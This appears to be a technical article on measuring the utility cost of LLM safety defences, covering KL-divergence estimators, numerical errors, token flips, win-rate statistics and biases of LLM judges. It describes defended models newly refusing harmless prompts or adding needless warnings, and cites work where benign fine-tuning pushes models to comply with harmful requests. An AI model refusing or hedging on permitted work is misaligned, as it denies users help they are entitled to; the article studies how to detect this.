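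In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the KL from the original chat model instead. They ranked harmless training examples by how strongly each was likely to push a model towards complying with requests, then fine-tuned models on the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples. On harmful requests, the highest-ranked examples caused large shifts, especially over the first few tokens, while the lowest-ranked examples caused very little change. Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to 91% of the requests in one test after training on the highest-ranked 1,000 examples from one dataset, compared with 5.9% for the original model and 1.4% after training on the lowest-ranked 1,000.

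A high KL in *SafeCOMM* means that a model is still far from the unsafe raw model, whereas in *DataShield* it means that a model has moved away from the safe original. Neither paper states the direction of its KL or which responses it scored, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not the KL values.

For a defence, the plots should compare the defended model with the undefended one and show benign and harmful prompts separately. *SAVeR²* includes such a pair of plots for models before and after safety training. With the method it proposes, the KL stays high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. At each position, the average includes only responses long enough to reach it. If half the responses are 20-token refusals, the average after token 20 comes only from the other half, so a plot should also show how many responses remain at each position.

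### Estimating KL from the sampled tokens

Sometimes a developer has only the probabilities of the tokens that the undefended model sampled, for example because a commercial service doesn't provide the rest. The average log-ratio, ln(*p*/*q*), is then an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but it can vary a lot from sample to sample and can even be negative.

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes two alternatives. One averages half the square of the log-ratio, which is never negative and varies less, but is biased. The other adds *q*/*p* − 1 to the log-ratio, which makes every value zero or positive. The added term averages zero, so the estimate remains unbiased. The table applies all three estimators to the first token in the opening example.

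| Sampled token | Frequency | Log-ratio | Half-squared | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 70% | +0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| Here | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorry | 10% | −1.099 | 0.603 | 0.901 |
| **Average** | | 0.126 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| **Standard deviation** | | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the KL would take about 1,200 samples with the plain log-ratio and about 430 with the corrected version.

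The correction can also make the estimate much worse. Amini and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee a lower variance and that the variance can be unbounded. Suppose a defence introduces a refusal, raising the probability of "Sorry" from 0.0001 to 0.5 and roughly halving every other token's probability. The true KL is 0.69 nats, and the plain log-ratio is close to that for almost every sampled token. The corrected value is about 0.19 for almost every token, but nearly 5,000 for "Sorry", which the undefended model samples once in 10,000 tries on average. With 1,000 samples, there is about a 90% chance that "Sorry" never appears and the corrected estimate is about 0.19. This is a serious drawback when measuring a defence that may cause over-refusal.

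When the full probabilities are available, neither correction is needed. The procedure described above samples the response but calculates the KL exactly at each position. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased and never has a higher variance than the plain log-ratio. They tested it on GPT-2, a small early language model, before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, and it gave the most stable estimates of the methods they compared. Some sampling error remains, because another set of responses would give a slightly different total.

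All these methods need text generated by the right model. On other text, the corrected estimate is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction, according to PyTorch's documentation for its implementation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) approximates the KL divergence between two models using a fixed set of prompts and responses. The estimate is half the variance, across responses, of the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. For example, if the differences on four responses are 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 nats, their variance is 0.065 and the estimated KL is about 0.03 nats per response.

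This is useful for comparing many models, because each one has to score the responses only once. Oyama and colleagues mapped 552 models this way, which would otherwise have taken about 152,000 separate comparisons. A developer could use it to compare many training seeds or defence strengths.

The approximation assumes that both models are close to whatever produced the responses, and a defence can easily break this assumption. In the earlier example, the defended model began answering in full sentences, and the log-likelihood of "Paris" fell by 2.2 nats. If every reference answer lost exactly 2.2 nats for the same reason, the differences would have no variance and the estimated KL would be zero, even though the models begin almost every reply differently. Checking the average difference as well as the variance would reveal the problem.

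### Rounding errors

Even the exact formula can give a wrong answer on a computer. When two models nearly agree, the KL is very small because larger positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Rounding errors in those terms can be as large as the KL itself.

Yang and colleagues tested the standard KL function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on compressed versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using float16 probabilities and 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. For two 8-bit versions, the function understated the average KL divergence by 19.0% and 4.4% and returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. With its "mean" setting, it returned exactly zero for both, because that setting divides by the vocabulary size as well as the number of tokens, and the result was too small for the number format.

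PyTorch users often replace negative values with zero, but that leaves the errors in the positive values and raises the average. Even an accurate version of the function overstated the KL by 16.5% and 4.4% when Yang and colleagues gave it the same rounded probabilities, because rounding had already removed too much detail.

Their remedy is to calculate the KL from the logits, the raw scores that a model produces before software converts them to probabilities. They also add *q* − *p* to each term of the sum so that no term can be negative. In the three-token example, this turns +0.236, 0 and −0.110 into 0.036, 0 and 0.090. The total is still 0.126, because each model's probabilities sum to one, but large terms no longer cancel. The method matched a reference calculated with 64-bit numbers on every token of every compressed version they tested.

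These results come from compression, and a defence may well change a model more than 8-bit storage does. Rounding error would hardly matter on harmful prompts if the KL is several nats, but it could matter on benign prompts, where a good defence changes the model very little. A developer without the specialised code can convert the logits to 64-bit numbers before calculating the probabilities, which takes more time and memory but removes nearly all of the rounding error from this step.

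## How large is a large KL divergence?

The same KL divergence can be reported as 0.018 bits per byte, 0.05 nats per token or, for a 200-token response, 10 nats in total. Multiplying bits per byte by ln 2 and by the number of bytes per token gives nats per token. English text has about four bytes per token, so the multiplier is about 2.8. Multiplying nats per token by the number of tokens in the response gives the total.

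| Bits per byte | Nats per token | Nats per 200-token response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 111 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 222 |

The number of bytes per token depends on the language and the tokenizer, so it is better to measure it on the test text than to assume four.

At 0.05 nats per token, the defended model gives each of the undefended model's tokens a probability about 5% lower, on a geometric average. Over a 200-token reply this compounds, making the whole reply about 22,000 times less probable. Any particular reply of that length is extremely improbable under both models, so this ratio is less alarming than it sounds. If the difference is spread evenly over the tokens, someone who could see both models' probabilities would correctly guess which model wrote a reply about 99% of the time, though the two models' replies might still be equally useful.

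Theoretical bounds on how far a score can change don't help when the KL divergence is as large as 10 nats. The standard bound for a score between 0 and 1 is √(KL/2), which allows any change once the KL of a whole response reaches 2 nats. To judge whether 10 nats is a lot, we have to compare it with the KL of model changes whose effects we already know.

### A scale for public models

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured many such changes. They scored about 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes each, with many public models. Like Oyama and colleagues, they estimated the KL between two models from how much the difference in their log-likelihoods varied across passages. The table gives their medians, with a conversion that assumes four bytes per token.

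| Comparison | Bits per byte | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| Pretraining runs with different seeds | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| 4-bit copy and its original | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Random pair of any type | 2.2 | 6.1 |

On this scale, a typical fine-tune moves a model about three times as far as a change of pretraining seed, and less than half as far as the gap between two random models of the same type. But the mean over the 66 pairs was 1.5 bits per byte, nearly four times the median, so a few fine-tunes must have moved their models much farther.

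The seed figure isn't a noise floor for a defence, because it comes from seven small models trained from scratch, each with its own initial weights and data order. Two runs of a defence start from the same trained model, so they should end up much closer together. The fine-tuned pairs are also a poor match, because they are general public fine-tunes, not specifically defences.

A bigger problem is that the scale doesn't agree with KL calculated token by token. The median for 4-bit copies converts to about 1.4 nats per token, but a direct measurement on one 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, from a study described below, gave 0.028, about 50 times smaller. Kishino and colleagues also found almost the same median for 8-bit copies (0.44 bits per byte) as for 4-bit ones, although 8-bit storage normally changes a model much less.

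The estimation method is a likely reason. Suppose compression lowers the log-likelihood by 0.1 nats per token on half the passages, perhaps the ones that contain code, and has no effect on the other half. For passages of 240 tokens, the difference is 24 nats on one half and zero on the other, which gives a variance of 144. Half the variance is 72 nats per passage, or 0.3 nats per token. The KL at each token could be far smaller, because small shifts in the same direction add up over a passage and the estimate squares the total.

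So a developer who measures 0.05 nats per token on sampled replies can't conclude that the defence moved the model 20 times less than a typical fine-tune. The figures from Kishino and colleagues can usefully be compared only with figures calculated in the same way, preferably on the same text.

### Accuracy at a given KL

The three studies below measured per-token KL divergence and accuracy on the same compressed models. None reports a result for a safety fine-tune, so they show what a KL value can mean for compression but only suggest what it might mean for a defence.

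In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (a separate paper from *SH_q*), Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models. At each noise level, they measured the KL divergence from the original model and tested the noisy model on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming and finding facts in long texts. All six models kept their original accuracy as long as the KL stayed below 0.01 nats per token. Above that, accuracy was most sensitive in mathematics and programming, and most robust in finding facts in long texts.

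There are three reasons not to treat a KL divergence of 0.01 as a safe limit. The KL in this study covers only the ten most probable tokens under the original model, so it could miss most of the change when a model starts refusing a request. The researchers also call benchmarks a "blunt instrument" for models this close to the original, so "kept its accuracy" means only that the tests showed no loss. Finally, the study used random noise, and the changes made by safety training are not random.

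Their results for models compressed with QTIP, another group's method, show how much the meaning of a KL value depends on the model. "Score kept" is the compressed model's average benchmark score as a share of the original's.

| Model | KL (nats per token) | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4 bits | 0.017 | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits | 0.051 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 4 bits | 0.024 | 99.9% |

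The 70-billion-parameter model had a larger KL divergence than the 4-bit version of the small model but lost almost none of its score. Helcig and colleagues therefore measure a slope for each model instead of using a universal threshold. They assume that the loss in score is proportional to KL when both are small, and estimate the slope from one compressed copy. For the small model, the 4-bit result gives a slope of about 1.2% of the score per 0.01 nats, so keeping 99% would require a KL below about 0.008. The 3-bit result gives a slope of 0.8%, so the loss is only approximately proportional to KL even within one model.

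In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether KL can be used to choose the best of several compressed models. They compared KL with the average score on a range of tests for 28 public versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a programming model. KL initially looked like a good guide, because its rank correlation with the score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, where −1 would mean that a higher KL always went with a lower score.

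Most of that correlation came from heavily compressed versions that were obviously worse. The correlation was 0.00 among the 17 Qwen versions with a KL of at most 0.064. Among the 16 Devstral versions with a KL of at most 0.027, it was −0.24, which could easily be chance. Using the median KL, the 99th percentile or a measure based on perplexity instead of the mean KL made no real difference.

These correlations are less conclusive than they look. The researchers chose each cut-off so that the correlation below it was not statistically significant, so the weak correlation is partly a result of that choice. An appendix repeats the analysis with a cut-off based on scores instead. With 17 models, a measured correlation of zero is also compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and +0.5. KL might still carry some information about quality below the cut-offs, but too little to choose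 between two models.

Nikolić and colleagues' explanation is more persuasive than the correlations alone. Like Kübler and colleagues, they point out that a model's score depends on the balance of drops and gains as well as on the number of answers that flip. KL had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of flips among the Qwen versions near the original, and 0.55 for Devstral. But it had no consistent relation to the share of flips that were gains, which decides whether the score rises or falls.

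KL was no better at predicting results on single questions. On programming problems, five of the Qwen versions had a KL only 8–22% higher on the problems they failed than on those they solved. When only one of two versions had solved a problem, the researchers guessed that it was the one with the lower KL. They were right 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. One version in each pair came from ByteShape, where the researchers work, so they have some commercial interest in showing that a higher KL doesn't matter.

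So a defence with a KL of 0.02 on harmless prompts has probably changed fewer replies than one with a KL of 0.04, but the lower KL is not evidence of higher utility.

### From KL to changed tokens

Another way to make a KL value concrete is to count token flips, the positions where the two models' most probable next tokens differ. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of probabilities. In the earlier three-token example, the probabilities moved from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the total variation is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. There is no token flip, because "Sure" is still the most probable token.

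Total variation also determines how often tokens sampled from the two models can match. If we coordinate the draws to match as often as possible, the probability of a match is 80% here, which is one minus the total variation. Helcig and colleagues report this overlap alongside KL because it is easier to interpret.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured KL, total variation and token flips on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The copies were made in nine ways, from rounding the weights to removing whole layers, and each was scored on the same fixed text as its original. The share of tokens that flipped was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of copies between 0.89 and 1.29. So if a compressed model has an average total variation of 0.03, about 3% of its tokens have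 probably flipped.

KL converts much less neatly:

share of tokens that flip ≈ factor × √KL

The factor multiplying √KL ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. At a KL of 0.02 nats per token, √KL is 0.141, so between 1.8% and 8% of tokens flip, or about 4 to 16 tokens in a 200-token reply.

The square root appears because a small disturbance changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of its size. A large reduction in KL can therefore produce a smaller reduction in flips. Halving the KL removes only about 29% of them. Felicio found this pattern in models that Google had trained to tolerate compression. Their KL was 0.29 to 0.57 times the value for ordinary compression, but they had 0.55 to 0.77 times as many flips.

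The factor varies mainly because the average KL doesn't show how the divergence is spread over the text. Suppose two texts both average 0.02 nats per token. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.02, so the square roots average 0.141. In the second, one token in ten has a KL of 0.2 and the rest have none, so the square roots average only 0.045. The second text would have about a third as many flips. Wikipedia text is closer to the first. Mathematics solutions resemble the second, because the model gives most tokens a probability near 1 and a few tokens account for most of the divergence.

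This makes it risky to compare KL values from different reports. Felicio took pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, and checked how often KL was lower for the one with more flips. This happened in 0.2% of pairs when both models were compressed from the same original and measured on the same text, 8.1% when the text differed, and 10.8% when the original model could differ as well. For total variation, the last two percentages were 0.7% and 1.3%.

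The ratio for total variation usually holds, but not always. It held for eight models on a set of programming answers that Felicio had not used before, but for one new model it fell to 0.91 on code. In Helcig and colleagues' results, a lightly compressed Qwen3-8B had a total variation of about 1%, while 1.9% of its tokens flipped. The two figures came from different texts, which may explain the difference. When both models can be run, it is better to count the flips directly, since this takes no more computation than KL.

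Counting flips still doesn't measure the damage. Felicio compared two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model after deleting some of the weights. One method deleted the smallest weights, and the other, Wanda, also considered how strongly the text activates each weight. On school mathematics, both copies had a KL of 0.10 nats per token and nearly the same share of flipped tokens, but the copy without its smallest weights lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the Wanda copy gained 4.8.

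### Why a defence may not behave like compression

Felicio did not test fine-tuning, and says that anyone applying these results to it must check them first. Flips and total variation are nearly equal when a change disturbs the model's raw scores roughly as random noise would. Compression comes close to this, since it lowered the gap between the top two tokens about as often as it raised it when they were nearly tied.

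Safety training pushes the model in chosen directions, so the relation can fail either way. Suppose the undefended model starts its replies with "Sure" 51% of the time and "Here" 49% of the time, and the defence swaps the two figures. The most probable first token changes in every reply, at no loss to users, although the total variation at that position is only 0.02 and the KL divergence is less than 0.001 nats.

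Now suppose the undefended model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9, and the defence lowers this to 0.5 and raises "Sorry" from almost zero to 0.4. The total variation is 0.4, and if the software samples its tokens, about 40% of users now get a refusal. A developer who counted only flips would miss this change, because "Sure" is still the most probable token.

The link between KL and accuracy may also differ between defended and compressed models. When a model is compressed, the correct answers it loses are nearly offset by wrong answers that become correct. New refusals lose correct answers without this offset, so a defence that causes them could lose more utility than a compressed model at the same KL. A defence that mostly changes the style of replies could lose less.

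One of Felicio's results does carry over, because it holds for any two sets of probabilities. The most probable token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half of its lead over the runner-up. If the undefended model gives "300" a probability of 0.90 and the next token 0.05, the defence has to move at least 0.425 of the probability to change the most probable token. So a small total variation at the tokens that matter most, such as the number in a dose, shows that the most probable token is the same.

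### Rare refusals and small averages

Suppose a defended model newly refuses 2% of harmless prompts and treats the rest exactly as before. On the refused prompts, KL(undefended ‖ defended) is 5 nats at the first token, as it would be if the defended model now refused them 99.3% of the time, since −ln 0.007 is about 5. The remaining tokens add nothing to the KL because they come from the undefended model's helpful reply, which the defended model predicts as well as before once it is past the opening.

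The average over all prompts is then 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 nats per response. If responses are 100 tokens long, that is 0.001 nats per token, a tenth of the level at which Helcig and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues found a difference of about the same size between two ways of running the same model. Total variation also looks reassuringly small, at 0.0002.

By contrast, if the harmless change from "Sure" to "Here is" at the start of every reply also had a first-token KL of 5 nats, it would average 0.05 nats per token, which is 50 times higher.

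Percentiles can reveal the refusals, but only if the developer calculates them over prompts. In the example, one token in 5,000 has changed, so the 99th and 99.9th percentiles over tokens are both zero. Over prompts, the 99th percentile is 5 nats, but the 95th is zero because only 2% of prompts changed. This doesn't contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found that high percentiles were no better than the mean at ranking compressed models, because here the percentile only has to show that some prompts changed far more than the rest.

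In a real fine-tune, the model's behavior on the other prompts changes a little too, and these small differences add up over a long reply. If the KL on ordinary prompts ranges from 2 to 15 nats per response, an extra 5 nats won't stand out. The KL of the first few tokens is therefore worth reporting separately, in both directions.

Any fixed percentile can miss rare failures. If the defended model refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts, the 99th percentile would also miss them. The simplest remedy is to sort the prompts by KL and read the replies to the worst 20 or 50. Many will differ only in style, but new refusals should be near the top. The set must also be large enough to include some prompts that the model now refuses. At a rate of 0.5%, a set of 200 prompts has a 37% chance of including none, and about 600 prompts are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one.

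### Building a scale for one model

The meaning of a KL value depends on the model, the text and the kind of change, so the developer needs reference values from the same model and prompts. One way to get them is to measure the KL divergence of several versions of the model with known modifications, rank them by that value, and see where the defended model falls in the ranking.

1. Sample replies to a set of harmless prompts from the undefended model, and score every model on them in the same way.
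2. Measure the noise floor by running the undefended model a second time, with whatever differences in software or hardware the comparison involves.
3. Measure the control fine-tune with at least two or three seeds, to see how much the KL varies between runs.
4. Measure some deliberately damaged copies, such as 4-bit and 3-bit versions of the undefended model, or copies with noise added to their weights.
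5. Add a copy with directed damage, for example one fine-tuned to refuse every question about a harmless subject that makes up 2% of the prompts.
6. Test the accuracy of every model on the ladder, then add the defended model.

Helcig and colleagues' method of measuring one compressed copy to find the slope is a simple precedent for step 4. The control and the over-refusing copy are there because a defence is not a form of compression. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

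| Model | Mean KL (nats per token) | First-token KL, 99th percentile over prompts | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, second run | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Control, three seeds | 0.028 to 0.032 | 0.6 to 0.9 | −0.6 to −0.2 |
| 4-bit copy | 0.030 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Over-refusing copy | 0.031 | 5.4 | −0.4 |
| **Defended** | **0.034** | **5.1** | **−0.5** |
| 3-bit copy | 0.150 | 2.0 | −9.0 |

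The defended model's mean KL is far above the noise floor but only just above the control's. Almost any fine-tune of this size would have moved the model about as far, so the mean gives little reason to blame the safety content. The first-token figure, however, is more than five times the control's highest value and close to that of the copy that refuses a whole subject. This suggests that the defence has introduced refusals on a small share of harmless prompts, and the developer should first read the replies with the highest KL.

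The ladder can show whether the defended model's KL is unusual for a fine-tune of this kind, and whether the measurement would reveal damage of a known type. If the over-refusing copy's first-token KL had been no higher than the control's, a low value for the defended model would have meant very little. The ladder can't be used to convert KL into accuracy, because the 4-bit copy and the control have the same mean KL but the copy lost about a point more accuracy. The defended model's accuracy therefore has to be measured directly.

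Apart from the fine-tunes, the ladder takes fairly little compute to make. Compressing a model or adding noise needs little or no training, and measuring each copy's KL takes only one pass over the saved replies. A developer who can't run several controls should at least include the second run and a 4-bit copy. But these two don't show how far an ordinary fine-tune would have moved the model, and without that, 0.034 is hard to interpret.

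### When the training has already penalised KL

Some defences include KL in the training objective. The developer picks a set of harmless prompts and trains the model to minimise

safety loss + *β* × KL from the undefended model on harmless prompts

where *β* controls how strongly the training penalises any change on those prompts. This can be a good way to preserve utility. But if the developer then reports a low KL on similar prompts as evidence that utility survived, the result shows little more than that the penalty worked.

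Without a KL penalty, a low KL on one set of harmless prompts suggests that the training hardly changed the model's ordinary behaviour, so its behaviour on other harmless prompts probably changed little too. A penalty undermines that inference because the training has held the KL down on those prompts in particular. Suppose the penalty used recipes, emails and travel plans. The KL might be 0.003 nats per token on new requests of the same kind and 0.2 on questions about drug interactions, which are closer to what the defence restricts. The low figure is still correct for people who want recipes, but it is weak evidence of how much the model has changed for a pharmacist asking about drug interactions.

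Similarly, the unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark* constrained the model's activations on Wikipedia text but still damaged its knowledge of introductory virology. A low KL divergence on Wikipedia would therefore have been weak evidence that the model had kept its knowledge.

A penalty on the average KL divergence can also fail on prompts it covers. In the earlier example, refusing 2% of harmless prompts adds only 0.001 nats per token to the average. Unless *β* is very large, training could still lead to these refusals if they slightly improve safety.

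The penalty affects the ladder too. A defence with a penalty may have a lower KL than a control without one while doing more damage elsewhere, so the control should have the same penalty, with the same prompts and the same *β*. The developer should also measure KL on harmless prompts that differ from those in the penalty, especially ones close to the restricted subjects. If the KL is much higher there than on the penalised kind of prompt, the penalty has protected only part of the model's ordinary use. A high KL on the penalised prompts means that the model changed even though the training discouraged it.

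## What do sampled responses reveal?

Log-likelihood and KL divergence score the defended and undefended models on existing text. Users read the text a model generates, and some faults appear only in that text. The defended model might refuse a harmless request, surround a good answer with warnings, or say "consult a professional" where the undefended model would have given a medication dose. It might also stop too early or get stuck repeating a phrase.

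Small errors can also build up over a long reply. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a defence lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%. If one wrong step spoils the result, the share of correct replies falls from 61% to 36%. Teacher forcing would show only the one-point change per step, because each model predicts every token from the given text instead of its own earlier output.

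### Collecting the pairs

The prompts should include one set from realistic use, such as past conversations with the model or WildChat (a public collection of real chatbot conversations), and one set of harmless requests that look harmful. As with KL, each set needs its own result.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows that ordinary questions alone can miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts. It tested defences for diffusion language models, which refine a whole stretch of text instead of writing strictly from left to right. With two of these defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. But on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, the undefended model refused 12.2%, and the two defences raised that rate by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points respectively. Both defences change the prompt rather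 than the weights, but a safety fine-tune could easily show the same pattern.

The shared settings should be the ones used in deployment, including the temperature, system prompt and length limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives two over-refusal rates on the same kind of sensitive but harmless requests. The model refused 0.09% of them with no system prompt and 0.47% on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. (On claude.ai the model also always reasons before answering, which may explain part of the gap.)

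One reply per prompt can miss a fault that appears only sometimes. If the defended model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, a single reply has an 80% chance of missing this, and five replies have a 33% chance. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put thousands of test prompts to six commercial models, then repeated the refused prompts four times, except the clearly harmful ones. Each model refused between 9 and 144 prompts on some attempts but not others. Extra replies don't replace extra prompts, though, so the developer should average the results within each prompt before calculating error bars.

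The developer then pairs the replies, removes the models' names and puts each pair in random order. Hiding the source is difficult if the defence visibly changes the replies, as the defence described earlier does by having the model assess the user's intent before it replies. The developer can remove that assessment if users won't see it. Otherwise it belongs in the comparison, even though the judge can use it to identify the models.

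### Counting wins

Suppose a judge compares one pair of replies for each of 500 prompts. The defended model wins 180, ties 120 and loses 200. If a tie counts as half a win, its score is (180 + 60)/500 = 48%. A score of 50% would mean the judge preferred neither model overall.

Each prompt contributes 1, ½ or 0 to this score. The average of the squares is (180 + 120 × ¼)/500 = 0.42, so the variance is 0.42 − 0.48² = 0.19. The standard error is √(0.19/500), or 1.95 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 52%. The result is therefore compatible with both no difference and a noticeable preference for the undefended model.

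Researchers report such results in different ways, so it helps to publish the numbers of wins, ties and losses. Leaving out the ties would give a win rate of 47.4%, and subtracting losses from wins would give −4 points.

The score measures how often the defended model wins comparisons, so 48% doesn't mean that it has lost 2% of its usefulness. The model might be very slightly worse on most prompts. Or it might refuse 4% of the prompts and be just as good on the rest, since losing 4% outright and splitting the other 96% evenly also gives 48%. A user who gets one of the refusals would find the second model much worse. A model that ends every reply with a clumsy sentence could lose nearly every comparison, even though its replies are only slightly less useful.

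The sample-size formula for accuracy also applies here, with the variance of 0.19 in place of the flip rate. If the models are truly equal, ruling out a loss of more than 5 points with 80% power takes about 470 prompts. A 2-point margin takes about 2,900, and the defended model could still refuse 4% of harmless prompts and stay within it.

### People and models as judges

People are the natural judges of whether a reply is useful, but they are slow and expensive, and many questions need an expert. Most developers therefore use a language model for most comparisons and check a sample of its judgments against human ones.

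*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used this design. Seven models rewrote their own replies to sensitive prompts to be safe but more helpful, and each was then fine-tuned on its rewrites. This is nearly the opposite of a defence, because it aims to increase helpfulness, but the comparison works the same way. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, saw the prompt and two replies and chose the one that better met the user's need, with ties allowed. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 27B's rewrites beat its original replies on 70.1% of one set of prompts and lost on 3.7%. Mistral 7B's rewrites won on only 22.9% and lost on 55.2%.

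Gemma, the judge, had also selected the training examples, so the fine-tuned models might just have learned to produce responses that Gemma would select. To check for this, Manoranjan and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other judges not used in the training, and both agreed with Gemma. They also asked people to judge about 50 of the pairs, and Gemma agreed with the majority on 75.5% of the helpfulness comparisons. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 88%.

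Disagreement of this size matters a lot if the judge consistently favours something that the defence changes. Random mistakes matter less because they mostly pull the score towards 50%.

### What judges reward besides quality

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured such preferences with pairs of replies that a fair judge should call a tie. In some pairs the replies were identical. In others they had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) or was padded to nearly three times the length. The figures below are the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer reply minus the share for the other.

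| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges favored markdown more than people did. On 30 of the pairs, these judges chose markdown 73–97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The five judges are no longer the newest models, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which tested fifteen, found a strong length preference in cheap judges and none in frontier ones. Developers therefore have to test the particular judge they use.

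Position had almost no effect in Soumik's test, at most 0.04. But the replies were identical, so a judge could easily see that neither was better. According to *DIAL* (2026), sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so position could have a larger effect when replies differ but are about equally good.

Randomizing the order of replies stops a judge's position preference from favouring either model, but the preference still shrinks the measured difference between them. Suppose the defended model deserves a score of 40%, and the judge picks whichever reply comes first in 30% of comparisons. The measured score is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% = 43%. Showing each pair in both orders, and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict, doesn't remove this 3-point error, but it does show how often the order decided the result. Soumik combined this swap with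 a scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with human verdicts rose by 11.5 points to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and by 7.5 points to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A judge that favours long replies is a particular problem when evaluating a defence, because it may reward added warnings. Correcting the scores statistically for length can cause the opposite error. If the defended model leaves out useful detail, its replies become both shorter and worse, and the correction hides a real loss of quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* argues more generally that comparison data alone can't separate quality from the judge's preferences about presentation.

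A better test measures how the judge reacts to the specific change. The developer can take 100 replies from the undefended model, add the kind of warning that the defended model writes, and have the judge compare them with the originals. If the versions with the warning win, that judge can't detect the loss of utility the warning causes. For markdown, the developer can convert both replies to plain text before judging, and test the formatting separately if it matters to users.

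Judges may also favour familiar text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier findings that models prefer their own writing, perhaps because they assign it a high probability. The undefended model is therefore a poor judge, since it will usually assign a higher probability to its own replies than to the defended model's.

### Judging the undefended model against itself

The developer finds the noise floor by sampling a second set of replies from the undefended model and having the judge compare it with the first. Both sets come from the same model and appear in random order, so the expected score is 50% whatever the judge's biases. The useful results are how often the judge picks a winner and how often it rates one reply much worse.

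Suppose the judge in the earlier example also marked replies that were much worse than the replies they were paired with. "Set A" contains the defended model's replies in the first column and the undefended model's second set of replies in the other column.

| | Defended against undefended | Undefended against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Set A wins | 180 | 186 |
| Ties | 120 | 130 |
| Set A loses | 200 | 184 |
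| Set A much worse | 29 | 9 |
| Set A much better | 9 | 10 |

The judge declared a winner in 380 of the 500 pairs, but it also declared one in 370 pairs where both responses came from the same model. Most of the wins and losses therefore reflect ordinary variation between samples rather than a change in behaviour.

The replies marked "much worse" are more informative. The defended model's reply was much worse on 29 prompts and much better on 9. If large gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided against the defended model would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. The difference of 20 replies is 4% of the prompts, enough to explain the whole drop from 50% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the interval from 44% to 52% would have missed the problem. The developer should read those 29 pairs first.

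### Reading the replies

Some faults are obvious to a reader but missing from the judge's instructions, so a report should include actual pairs of responses. A random selection shows what users can normally expect, and the worst pairs show how bad the defended model's failures are. The developer should say how each set was chosen, for example "20 prompts drawn with a random seed fixed in advance" and "the 20 pairs with the largest losses according to the judge". Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the pairs were picked to make the model look good. It helps to include the worst pairs from the self-comparison too, since any model sometimes writes a bad reply.

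Reading 20 random pairs can rule out only common faults. If a share *f* of the defended model's replies has a fault, the chance that 20 random replies contain none is (1 − *f*)²⁰. This chance is 5% when *f* is 13.9%, so if we find no fault in 20 pairs, we can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 14%. The limit falls to about 5% with 60 fault-free pairs and about 1% with 300.

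These limits assume that the reader notices every fault. If the reader notices only half of them, 20 clean pairs are consistent with a fault rate of up to 28%. Readers can easily spot padding but may miss a wrong dose unless they check it.

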